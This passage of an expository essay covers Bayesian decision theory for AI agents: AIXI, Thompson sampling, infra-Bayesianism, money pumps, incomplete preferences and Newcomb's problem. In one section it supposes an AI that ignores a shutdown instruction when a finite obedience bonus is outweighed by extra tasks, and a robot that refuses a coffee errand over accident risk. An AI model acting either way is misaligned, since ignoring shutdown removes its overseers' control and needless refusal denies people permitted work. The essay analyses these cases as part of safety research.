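For example, an agent might choose repeatedly between two levers. It knows that the first gives a reward of 0.5 each time. The second gives either 1 every time or nothing every time, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.05 to the better possibility. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, so the total value of always pulling the first lever is 5. Trying the second is worth 10 if it gives 1, and 4.5 if it gives nothing and the agent goes back to the first. Under the agent's probabilities, the expected value of trying it is 4.775, which is less than 5, so the agent never does. If the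 second lever really gives 1, the agent will forever get half the reward it could have had, and it will never observe anything that contradicts its beliefs because it only pulls the first lever.

The agent is still Bayes-optimal, because the experiment has lower expected utility than the known lever under its own probabilities. A more patient agent, which discounted rewards by only 1% per step, would choose the experiment, since it would value the known lever at 50 and the experiment at about 52.

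### When the agent is sure to catch up

Hutter calls a policy self-optimising if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class. He found that if any policy is self-optimising, the Bayes-optimal policy is too.

Suppose a rival policy falls short of the best possible average reward by at most d in every environment. Its average shortfall across environments, weighted by their prior probabilities, is then also at most d. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average reward, so its weighted average shortfall is at most d too. The true environment contributes its prior weight w times the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall there, and no environment contributes a negative amount, so the shortfall in the true environment is at most d/w. If d = 0.001 and w = 0.01, it is at most 0.1. This limit shrinks towards zero as the rival's shortfall does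 over a longer life.

A bad prior in this setting delays the agent without misleading it permanently. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* shows that the condition holds for environments in which

- the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action,
- some policy keeps returning to every possible situation, so that no mistake is permanent.

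If later rewards count for less, the agent must also become more patient as it ages. A fixed discount of 10% per step doesn't make it more patient, as the lever example shows, but weighting step k by 1/k² does. At step 10, the next reward then counts for about 83% as much as the present one, and at step 1,000 for 99.8% as much. Leike and Hutter confirm that no dogmatic prior can hold the agent back forever in this class.

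### Traps

Suppose the agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to a reward of 0 at every step, and the agent can't go back after choosing. It assigns probability 0.7 to the left door being the good one, so it goes left. If it is wrong, it finds out at once and predicts perfectly from then on, but it still gets a reward of 0 at every step because no action can change that.

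No policy does well in both possible worlds. Going left fails in one, going right fails in the other, and tossing a coin averages 0.5 in each. Hutter's theorem does not apply here because there is no self-optimising policy for the Bayesian agent to match. It does not apply to AIXI either, because the class of all computable environments contains both of these worlds and many other traps.

An agent with the wrong prior about the doors can do well only by luck, and the same is true of its rivals. An agent that always goes right does better in the world where right is good, but only because its habit happens to suit that world.

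### AIXI in the long run

A weaker standard is asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if the value of its policy, given its history so far, converges to the best value still available. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not meet this standard in every computable environment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that it would.

Tor Lattimore and Hutter (2011) gave another negative result, which covers all deterministic agents and so any perfect Bayesian agent with a fixed tie-breaking order. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) states it for values between 0 and 1. For any deterministic policy and any margin below 1/4, there is a computable environment in which the policy is not certain to get within that margin of the best value and stay there.

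The obstacle is that an environment can change late, so a detour that has never been worthwhile might at any moment start leading somewhere better. An agent that stops checking the detour will miss any later improvement, but checking forever loses utility in worlds where the detour never improves.

### Thompson sampling

Adding randomness helps when the agent's probabilities are wrong. In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if that environment were the true one. After a while it updates its probabilities on what it has seen and draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the agent's expected shortfall converges to zero in every environment with positive prior weight.

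With the two levers, each draw has a 5% chance of selecting the world where the untried lever pays 1. When that happens, the agent pulls that lever and learns what it pays. After 60 draws, the chance that the agent still hasn't tried the lever is under 5%.

The guarantee concerns averages over possible histories. Leike and colleagues give an example where the agent makes the same detour infinitely often, though more and more rarely, and loses reward each time. They suspect that the agent would avoid this if it drew a new environment at every step, given strong assumptions about discounting. Kim and Lee's more recent agent gets around the 2011 result by acting at random a small, fixed fraction of the time. It can come within any chosen margin of the best value and stay there, provided that its hypotheses include the truth about the results of its own behaviour.

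Thompson sampling can do far worse than the Bayes-optimal policy, judged by the agent's own probabilities. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the first of 101 levers pays 0.99, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever every time and misses 1 unit of reward over 100 steps. Thompson sampling always draws a world in which some other lever is best, so it tries about 50 levers before it finds the right one, and misses about 50 units. Thompson sampling does have a better guarantee about the distant future. This is consistent with the optimality claim, which compares agents by their expected utility under the prior, because the agent's utility function may give the distant future very little weight.

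Asymptotic optimality is also a strange goal when there are traps. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.9 for every step it stays in a corridor. A door leads to a reward of 1 at every step for ever with probability 0.001, and to 0 for ever otherwise. A Bayesian agent stays in the corridor. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually go through the door, because it cannot tell from the corridor where the door leads, and if the door is good, it would get 0.1 less than the optimum at every step by staying. If it falls into the trap, all its actions are equally bad, so it counts as acting optimally from then on.

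Leike and colleagues therefore also consider regret, which is how much less total reward an agent gets than if it had followed the best policy from the start. Regret does include the reward lost by falling into a trap. They show that Thompson sampling's regret per step goes to zero, but only if the discount schedule is suitable and the environment is "recoverable", meaning that an agent that switches to the best policy late loses little by having started badly. The two-door environment is not recoverable, and no agent can guarantee low regret in it.

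### When the truth has no place in the prior

All these results assume that the true environment has a positive prior weight. Suppose 20% of the boxes are good, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that 60% are good or that 90% are. Conditioning soon makes it almost certain that 60% are good, because that hypothesis fits the lights less badly than the other. It keeps opening boxes after green lights and losing 1.28 per box forever. It expects 80% of the boxes it opens to be good and finds that only 40% are. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, so a failure they share doesn't lower the probability of the leading one.

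The agent may never settle on one of its false hypotheses. Suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and the agent, starting from even odds, considers only a 60% or a 40% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or 100 tails is ordinary, and it gives odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1 for the hypothesis it favours. The agent will then be almost certain which way the coin is biased, but if the tosses continue forever, it will change its mind about the direction infinitely often.

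In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy explained that a Bayesian agent whose prior leaves out the true environment has no general guarantee of doing well. Some results still hold if the environment settles into a stable long-run pattern, but she considers this a strong assumption that realistic cases don't meet. She also argued that the problem is hard to fix by enlarging the prior. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each one has to be simpler than the agent. If the world contains the agent, or another agent that can predict it, then the world is too complex to be one of its hypotheses.

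Unlimited computing power doesn't remove this difficulty. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contained a second AIXI would be outside that prior.

### Guarding against the worst case

Kosoy and Alex Appel's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis leave some probabilities unspecified, whereas an ordinary hypothesis assigns a definite probability to everything. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of binary digits, and the hypothesis is that every second digit is 0. The set contains every distribution that makes this certain, whatever probabilities it assigns to the remaining digits. An agent can then learn and use this one regularity even if the rest of the sequence is too complex for any computer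 to predict.

The agent evaluates a policy under such a hypothesis by its lowest expected utility across the set. If it has several hypotheses, it averages these worst cases, weighted by a prior. Suppose it knows only that between 20% and 70% of the boxes are good:

| Policy | 20% good | 70% good | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | −7.6 | 3.4 | −7.6 |
| Never open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open if green | −1.28 | 4.52 | −1.28 |
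| Open if red | −6.32 | −1.12 | −6.32 |

The cautious agent never opens a box. This saves it from losing an average of 1.28 per box if the true proportion is 20%, but it forgoes an average gain of 3.36 per box if the proportion is 60%. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 45%, the middle of the range, would open after green and expect to gain 1.62 per box. If the range ran from 40% to 70% instead, the cautious agent would also open after green, because it would average at least 1.04 per box.

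Kosoy points out that this pessimism suits games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, since the opponent is looking for the worst case. Most boxes have no such opponent, and there the agent's caution lowers its utility whenever the true probabilities are better than the worst in the set.

Worst-case reasoning, like the rule that minimises the largest shortfall, can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose the probability that a box is good is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and a fair coin flip determines which of two bets the agent may take. After heads, the bet gains 10 if the box is good and loses 6 if it is bad. After tails, it gains 10 if the box is bad and loses 6 if it is good. The plan to take whichever bet comes up has an expected value of 2 whatever the probability, because an error in the probability lowers the value of one bet by as much as it raises the value of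 the other.

Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only the current bet, the worst case is a probability of 0.2, which makes the bet worth −2.8, so it declines. It would decline after tails for the same reason, so it ends up with 0 instead of a guaranteed average of 2.

Kosoy and Appel remedy this by attaching two numbers to each distribution in the set. One is the probability the distribution gave to the events that have happened, and the other is the expected utility it gives to the possibilities that did not come about. After heads, the agent still counts what its plan would have earned after tails. Taking the bet then has a total value of 2 under every distribution. Declining it has a total value of −1.4 in the worst case, when the probability is 0.8, so the agent takes the bet and follows its plan. The drawback is that possibilities the agent knows did not happen still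 affect its choices, which is never true of a Bayesian agent.

At the time of the interview, Kosoy and Appel had upper limits on how much reward such agents could miss, but only for some toy settings. The approach still requires the truth to lie inside one of the sets. If an agent assumes that between 40% and 70% of the boxes are good when only 10% are, it opens the box after green and averages −2.44, although it calculated that it would average at least 1.04.

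## Must an agent that avoids certain losses be an expected-utility maximiser?

Someone who doesn't care about expected utility needs some other reason to behave like a perfect Bayesian agent. The usual reason is that any other kind of agent will sometimes choose a dominated option, and so accept a loss it could have avoided. If so, an agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility to avoid such losses, even if it has no concept of expected utility. Support for this claim comes from representation theorems, sure-loss arguments and the complete class theorem.

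### Representation theorems

A representation theorem starts from an agent's preferences and shows that, if they meet certain conditions, some utility function reproduces them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem sets four conditions on preferences among lotteries. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good, and transitivity rules out circular rankings. The other two are:

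- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers a gamble between A and C to B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers B when that chance is low enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for every other probability above zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to derive numerical utilities from such preferences. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If they are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is 0.75. Completeness and continuity ensure that some such lottery exists. Independence lets us replace Bangkok with this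 lottery inside any larger lottery without changing the person's ranking. Every lottery over the three cities then reduces to a chance of Cardiff, which equals its expected utility, and the person prefers lotteries with a higher chance.

Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from an agent's preferences. If an agent would rather win a prize when the box is good than when it is bad, the agent must consider a good box more probable. This inference works only if the prize is worth the same in both states. An umbrella, for example, is worth more in rain than in sunshine. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, list this condition, called state independence, among Savage's assumptions and do without it in their own work. A 1963 theorem by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann also yields both a utility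 function on consequences and beliefs about states, as *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025) notes.

The converse of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result also holds, so no utility function can represent an agent that violates any of the four conditions. But the theorem isn't about losses, and it doesn't give a reason to satisfy the conditions.

### Dutch books and money pumps

Sure-loss arguments try to supply that reason. A Dutch book is a set of bets that exploits an agent's probabilities to guarantee it a loss. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to a box being good and 0.5 to it being bad. It will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the box is good, and 50 cents for one that returns $1 if it is bad. It pays $1.10 for both bets and exactly one returns $1, so it loses 10 cents either way. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could guarantee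 the agent a loss by buying both bets from it.

A second Dutch book works against agents that don't condition. With the usual test, a box that shows green has a 0.8 probability of being good. Suppose the agent accepts this probability before the test but would lower it to 0.7 after seeing green.

1. The bookmaker sells it a bet for 80 cents that returns $1 if the box is good, with a full refund if the light is red.
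2. He adds a side bet that gains the agent 4 cents on green and costs it 6 cents on red, which is fair because green has a probability of 0.6.
3. If the light is green, he buys the first bet back for 70 cents.

After green, the agent has lost 10 cents on the first bet and gained 4 on the second. After red, it gets its refund and loses 6 cents. Either way it is 6 cents poorer, and to guarantee this the bookmaker only had to know how the agent would update.

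Neither argument shows that the agent should combine its probabilities with utilities in any particular way. Money pumps are about preferences. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They start with a slice of mushroom and pay a penny to swap it for pineapple. They then swap for free to onion and back to mushroom, which leaves them with their original slice and a penny less.

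The same thing can happen when an agent trades quantities of goods. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade. No single price of oranges in apples can explain all three trades.

These arguments assume that the agent would rather keep the penny than enjoy the swaps. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, an online essay from 2026, objects that if the options were cities, a traveller might happily pay to visit each in turn and end up back at the first. Arbital partly answers this objection by noting that the penny can stand for anything the agent values, including the time it spends swapping.

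Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Bales (2023) reports in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that philosophers have constructed money pumps against agents that violate any of the first three, but not against agents that violate only continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to remove any risk of disaster, however small, which Bales calls "quasi-exploitation". This looks odd, but each penny buys a reduction in risk, so the agent doesn't suffer a certain loss.

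### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, compares policies by how well they do in each possible world, without using a prior. *Complete Class*, an online essay, argues for it over betting arguments, in which an agent's reason to change its real decisions is how it would behave in imaginary games. With Wald's theorem, the reason is a better policy for the decision the agent actually faces.

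In the box example, we can write each policy's averages on good and bad boxes as a pair: (8, −3.6) for "open if green", (0, 0) for "never open" and (2, −8.4) for "open if red". An agent that follows "open if green" 30% of the time and "never open" 70% of the time averages (2.4, −1.08). This mixture beats "open if red" on both kinds of box, so it has higher expected utility under any prior, and no prior makes "open if red" the best policy.

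"Open if green" also dominates "open if red" without any mixing, but some options are dominated only by a mixture. Suppose a dealer offers a contract that pays 4 if the box is good and loses 2 if it is bad. "Open if green" does worse than the contract on bad boxes, and "never open" does worse on good ones, so neither dominates it. But tossing a coin to choose between them averages 4 on good boxes and −1.8 on bad ones, which dominates the contract. The contract is not the best choice under any prior, because it is better than "never open" only if the probability of a good box is above 1/3, and better than "open if green" only if that probability is below about 0.29.

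A policy is undominated if no policy or random mixture of policies dominates it. The theorem is that, with finitely many worlds, observations and actions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some prior that gives every world a positive probability.

Hutter's proof that a Bayes-optimal policy is always Pareto optimal gives half of this. The other half can be proved geometrically. Each policy is a point on a graph, with its average on good boxes on the horizontal axis and its average on bad boxes on the vertical. Mixtures of policies fill in the four-sided shape between the points. If a policy is undominated, nothing in the shape lies above it and to its right, so one can draw a line through its point with the whole shape on one side and every possible improvement on the other. The slope of this line gives the prior. For mixtures of "open if green" and "never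 open", the line runs along the edge between them, and the prior that makes every point on this edge equally good is 3.6/11.6, or about 0.31.

The finite version of the theorem has some strong premises:

- The agent may randomise, and it values a mixture at the average utility of its parts.
- A utility function already scores every outcome in every world.
- The probability of each observation in each world is known.

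*Complete Class* calls the last premise strange in an argument for using probabilities, and removes it by treating errors of observation as part of the world. A good box that shows red and a good box that shows green are then separate worlds. This weakens the conclusion, because "open if red" now gains 10 in one of the four worlds, where "open if green" gains nothing, and so is no longer dominated. It is the best policy for an agent that thinks good boxes usually show red. The theorem rules it out only for agents that already accept that green is more common with good boxes than with bad ones.

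### Incomplete preferences

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. The representation theorems are not about dominated strategies, and Dutch books constrain only probabilities. The complete class theorem does involve dominance, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps depend on assumptions about how the agent will respond to a series of offers, so they aren't theorems.

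He considers completeness the weakest condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of comparing teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers think rationality doesn't require an agent to be able to make this comparison. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that the gaps in an agent's preferences can be filled without breaking the other conditions.

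An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a house by the sea and a house in the mountains. If it were indifferent, offering $100 with the house by the sea would make it prefer that one. If it still had no preference after the $100 was offered, its preferences would be incomplete.

This agent could be exploited through a pair of swaps, but its preferences don't require it to accept both. It starts with the house by the sea and $100, and may swap them for the house in the mountains, since it doesn't prefer what it has. If it then swaps the mountain house for the house by the sea without the $100, it ends up worse off than it started. Thornley suggests that it follow a policy of never choosing anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the house by the sea with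 $100, it would refuse the same house without the money.

This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and the policy now rules out B because B is worse than A. The policy could force a bad choice only if the only other option, C, were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have kept A, and so would never have faced the choice between B and C.

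Benavoli and colleagues represent incomplete preferences with several utility functions at once. In one version, the agent rejects an option only if another is better according to all of them. Someone with such preferences who has to choose between the two houses repeatedly may pick the sea house one day and the mountain house the next. An observer who assumed a single utility function would mistake the switch for an error. This worries Benavoli and colleagues because developers of AI systems often collect human preferences through forced choices.

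### The replies

One reply is that preferences are just dispositions to choose. An agent has to choose something, so on this view its preferences are automatically complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this view is popular among economists, while most philosophers treat preferences as judgements that explain choices. The reply also doesn't explain why an agent might pick arbitrarily between two houses and still pick arbitrarily when one of them comes with $100. An agent that valued the houses equally would take the one with the money.

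Bales leans towards the defenders on this point. He wants to model how an agent behaves, whereas he takes Thornley to be asking whether the agent really decides by maximising expected utility. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his own purpose, but he doesn't argue this in detail.

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* has a more ambitious reply. It avoids starting from preferences and makes two assumptions about behaviour:

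1. The agent's choice depends only on the list of lotteries in front of it.
2. If the agent can appoint a successor to face a choice that isn't yet known, it appoints one that would choose as it would itself, or does something that leads to the same chances of each outcome.

With finitely many outcomes, the agents that satisfy both assumptions are exactly those that maximise expected utility and settle ties by a second utility function, then a third, and so on. The proof uses the fact that two different appointments can give the agent the same list of lotteries. If the agent's choices in two situations conflicted, one could construct two such appointments that required different successors. The first assumption makes the agent choose the same way in both, so it would get at least one wrong.

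Thornley's policy violates the first assumption. When an agent following it chooses between the mountain house and the house by the sea, its choice depends on whether it once turned down the house by the sea with $100. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent may take account of options it has given up. One argument for ignoring them is that they affect nothing that can still happen. Thornley's side can answer that remembering them does the agent no harm and protects it from a loss, so competence alone doesn't rule out taking them into account.

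### How much does exploitation matter?

Avoiding dominated options will shape how agents develop only if the benefits justify the effort. Bales considers future AI systems as capable as humans and doubts that they would become completely immune to exploitation. Company boards face strong competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which leaves it open to exploitation like the pizza eater. Either nobody exploits the board, or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

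A money pump does damage only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. That person could also lie to the agent or threaten it, and satisfying all four conditions wouldn't protect the agent from either. Immunity to money pumps also takes effort and computation, and an agent with circular preferences might not want a successor without them, since the successor would sometimes pay for things the original likes less. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems towards approximating expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet.

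An agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need to save computation, so this argument is about which agents are likely to exist. It leaves open whether an ideal agent could avoid exploitation in some other way.

### Behaving as if one had a prior

Clifton and a co-author, both AI safety researchers, argue that an agent that avoids certain losses could use a procedure very different from expected-utility maximisation. Avoiding dominated strategies shows at most that the agent's behaviour can be described with some prior and utility function. It doesn't show that the agent should write down probabilities and maximise anything, nor does it show which prior the agent should have.

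Suppose an agent thinks that the probability of a good box is between 0.2 and 0.7, and doesn't settle on a single number. It rejects a plan only if another has a higher expected utility at every probability in this range. "Open if green" beats "always open" throughout the range, so the agent rejects "always open". "Never open" is best at the lower end and "open if green" at the upper end, so it rejects neither. The agent picks "never open" because it would rather not break seals, and sticks to that plan. Clifton and his co-author call this kind of rule for choosing plans "Dynamic Strong Maximality", and say that an agent can follow it without exposing itself to sure losses.

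An observer could explain the agent's behaviour by giving it a prior of 0.25, but the agent doesn't believe the probability is 0.25. Arbital acknowledges the same limit in its example of Robert, a hospital administrator who accepts every way of saving a life for under $500,000 and rejects every one that costs over $600,000. If he has no options between those amounts, his choices fit a price of $510,000 or $590,000 per life equally well, and he may never have thought of a price.

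Choosing between priors therefore requires other principles, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. Clifton and his co-author think people should judge these principles on their merits, and that an appeal to "winning" can't replace them. They also mention Brian Hedden's view that the same agent at two different times is, in effect, two decision-makers. If so, an agent has no duty to make today's choices fit the ones it made yesterday, and a loss that results from several choices together need not show that any of them was irrational.

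### Does the conclusion say anything?

Even a successful argument might prove very little, because one can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. This looks like a money pump, but the agent may prefer a banana to an apple at the first step, a carrot to a banana at the second and an apple to a carrot at the third. Its preferences then aren't circular, and it has got what it wanted at every step.

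We can describe any finite run of behaviour as maximising expected utility, even that of a creature that just twitches on the ground, by assigning a utility of 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it did and 0 to every other history.

*Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* shows that this also undermines the sure-loss arguments. A money pump requires the agent to meet the same outcome at several points in a sequence of choices. If an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, and the agent cares about how it got there, the same outcome may never come up twice, so the arguments may not apply. Defining outcomes narrowly, for example as amounts of money, lets the arguments apply but limits what the agent can care about.

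The essay suggests a way round this. It stipulates an agent that cares only about having as much money as possible. A decision rule that leads this agent into an avoidable loss isn't a good general rule, just as philosophers reject a rule that fails in Newcomb's problem, where the chooser also wants only money. Maximising expected utility may be the simplest rule that avoids such losses. This is an argument from simplicity, not a proof, and the essay leaves out many of its steps.

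The claim that an agent maximises expected utility helps predict its behaviour once we limit what its utility function can be. Bales adds that we must also limit its probabilities. If we know that an agent wants only the payoffs in the box example and accepts the figures for the light, we can predict that it won't follow "open if red". Without those limits, it might follow that rule because it believes that red means good or because it enjoys opening boxes under a red light.

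The triviality problem arises only when one tries to infer a utility function from behaviour. It doesn't affect the perfect Bayesian agent in the same way, because the agent's prior and utility function are fixed before it acts.

### Risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rival theory for agents that care about the spread of an option's possible results as well as their average. Such an agent starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function squares the probability, opening the box untested is worth −12 + 0.6² × 22 = −4.08, so the agent leaves it closed, although opening it has an expected utility of 1.2.

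Now offer the agent the free test. After green, opening is worth −12 + 0.8² × 22 = 2.08, so it would open the box. But before the test, the plan "open if green" has a 12% chance of −12, a 40% chance of 0 and a 48% chance of 10. It is worth

−12 + 0.88² × 12 + 0.48² × 10 ≈ −0.40

The agent would rather commit to never opening the box, which guarantees it 0, but it knows that a green light would change its mind. It will therefore pay 0.2 to avoid seeing the light. This leaves it with a certain −0.2, when it could have taken the test, left the box closed and been certain of 0. For the same reason, it would rather appoint a successor that never opens boxes than one like itself.

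The agent can avoid this loss by committing to leave the box closed. It would then have to act against its preferences after a green light, which is a greater sacrifice than Thornley's policy requires.

The complete class theorem has less force against this agent. With a 0.6 probability of a good box, the dealer's contract is worth −2 + 0.6² × 6 = 0.16 to it, more than any policy or mixture in the example. Under the theorem, the contract is dominated, because a coin toss between "open if green" and "never open" averages at least as much on both kinds of box. This assumes that the agent judges a coin toss by its average, which an agent that cares about spread has no reason to do. *Complete Class* sketches a way to avoid this assumption by treating the result of the toss as part of the world, so that heads and tails are separate worlds. If heads means "open if green", the agent averages −3.6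 on a bad box after heads, which is worse than the contract's −2, so the coin toss no longer dominates the contract.

### Lexically ordered values

Another rival to the expected-utility maximiser ranks options by one utility function and uses a second only to break ties. Its preferences violate continuity but satisfy the other three conditions, so the known money pumps don't work against it.

Benavoli and colleagues want an AI system to rank obeying an instruction to shut down above completing any number of tasks. It would compare its options by obedience first and tasks second. If it instead got a bonus of 100 for obeying and 1 for each task it completed, it would gain by ignoring the instruction whenever that let it complete more than 100 extra tasks. An infinite bonus wouldn't work either, because every obedient option would have infinite utility and the system couldn't choose between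 them. If the number of tasks has a known limit, a large enough finite bonus leads to the same choices as the ranking, so the two kinds of agent differ only when the stakes have no limit.

Such an agent has no single utility function, so it is an exception if an expected-utility maximiser must have one. Under the definition used in the theorem about successors, it is still an expected-utility maximiser, because that definition allows further utility functions to break ties.

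Uncertainty causes a more practical difficulty. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive out for coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider an instruction to shut down easier to handle because it is clear and its consequences are easier to model. If an agent gives every possibility a positive probability and calculates exactly, two actions will almost never carry the same risk to its highest value. The agent will therefore hardly ever consult the second function on its list, and will behave much like an expected-utility maximiser that cares only about the first.

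## When does another agent do better, and are those cases contrived?

In every comparison so far, the environment has responded only to what agents do. Suppose instead that a judge reads each agent's program before the agent acts, and gives 100 units of utility to every agent except a perfect Bayesian one. In the example with the box and the free test, an agent that never opens a box then gets 100, while the perfect Bayesian agent's expected utility is still 3.36.

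Even if the Bayesian agent knows exactly how the judge works, this doesn't help, because the judge has already read the agent's program and no action the agent takes will change what she read. This is the clearest gerrymandered case, and it breaks the proof's condition that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) makes an exception for such cases, holding that a rational agent almost always gets a better outcome than an irrational one, except when others know that it is rational and treat it worse for that reason.

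If the agent hears about the judge in time and can rewrite its own program, then rewriting is one of its actions. The prize is worth far more than anything in the box, so the agent rewrites itself and collects 100. This is a good choice, but the agent is no longer a perfect Bayesian agent when it gets the prize.

### A judge for every agent

Every agent is vulnerable to this, not just Bayesian ones. For any agent, one can imagine a judge who pays everyone else, so no agent is best in every environment. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to take whichever action comes first in the alphabet. This is usually a terrible rule, but it does very well if a reliable predictor rewards the agents that follow it and punishes everyone else.

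We learn little from such cases about which agent decides well. We can just as easily imagine a judge who pays only perfect Bayesian agents as one who pays only the others. If the two judges are equally probable, every agent's expected payment from them is 50, so the comparison again depends on the boxes.

### Paying for an action

An environment that pays for a certain action, even one that looks foolish, is different. Suppose a sponsor gives 100 to anyone who opens a box after a red light. Opening it then is normally worth −5.4, so the payment raises its value to 94.6. A Bayesian agent that knows about the sponsor opens the box and gets the payment like anyone else.

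The agent can also find this out for itself by experimenting. Suppose it faces a series of separate boxes and assigns a probability of 0.01 to the sponsor existing. Opening one box after a red light then has an expected utility of −5.4 + 0.01 × 100 = −4.4. But if the sponsor exists, the agent will gain 94.6 at every later red light, so the experiment adds 0.946 to the expected value of each one. If the agent expects at least five more red lights and values later utility as much as present utility, these expected gains exceed the initial expected loss of 4.4.

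The agent must give the sponsor a positive probability, and an impatient agent may never run the experiment. These limits apply to learning anything. Learning doesn't help with the judge, because even if the agent fully knows her rule, it has no action that wins the prize.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. The judge's contest is unfair because she pays for an agent's decision procedure rather than its behaviour. A problem is also unfair if an agent does worse because of what it would do in another problem.

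A decision theory is advice about what to do, so there is good reason to restrict its tests to cases where the result depends on what one does. This reason applies to every kind of agent, and the restriction protects the alphabetical agent from a hostile judge as much as it protects any other.

The restriction is still hard to state precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares point out a difficulty involving copies, which also arises for the perfect Bayesian agent. Suppose a referee puts a copy of the agent in another room and asks each to press a left or right button. Anyone who presses a different button from the copy wins 10. The agent and its copy have the same program and the same information, so they press the same button and the agent wins nothing. If the copy presses left, any rival can win by pressing right.

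The prize depends only on which buttons the players press, so the problem technically meets the definition. But it seems unfair to the one agent that has a copy in the other room. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that each rival should play against a copy of itself instead, but they don't know a general way to find the matching game for an unfair problem.

The claim that the perfect Bayesian agent loses only in contrived cases is empty if we call every case in which it loses "contrived". We therefore have to define the word before we classify the cases, and some of the cases that meet the definition are uncomfortable.

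### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the visible $1,000 behind. Suppose she is right 99% of the time and each dollar counts as one unit of utility. The problem is fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the predictor cares about what the agent takes and not about how it decides. An agent that takes only the opaque box will probably find the million, whether it calculated carefully or chose "one box" over "two boxes" by alphabetical order.

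Evidential reasoning asks how much money the agent can expect, given that it takes a certain action:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent that reasons causally judges an action by what it would bring about. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and the agent can't change that now. If the probability that the box is full is p, taking only that box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. An agent that follows causal decision theory therefore takes both boxes, while one that follows evidential decision theory takes only one.

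Both agents maximise expected utility, and they can have the same probabilities and the same utility function. They divide the possibilities into worlds in different ways:

| | Prediction right (0.99) | Prediction wrong (0.01) | Box full (p) | Box empty (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

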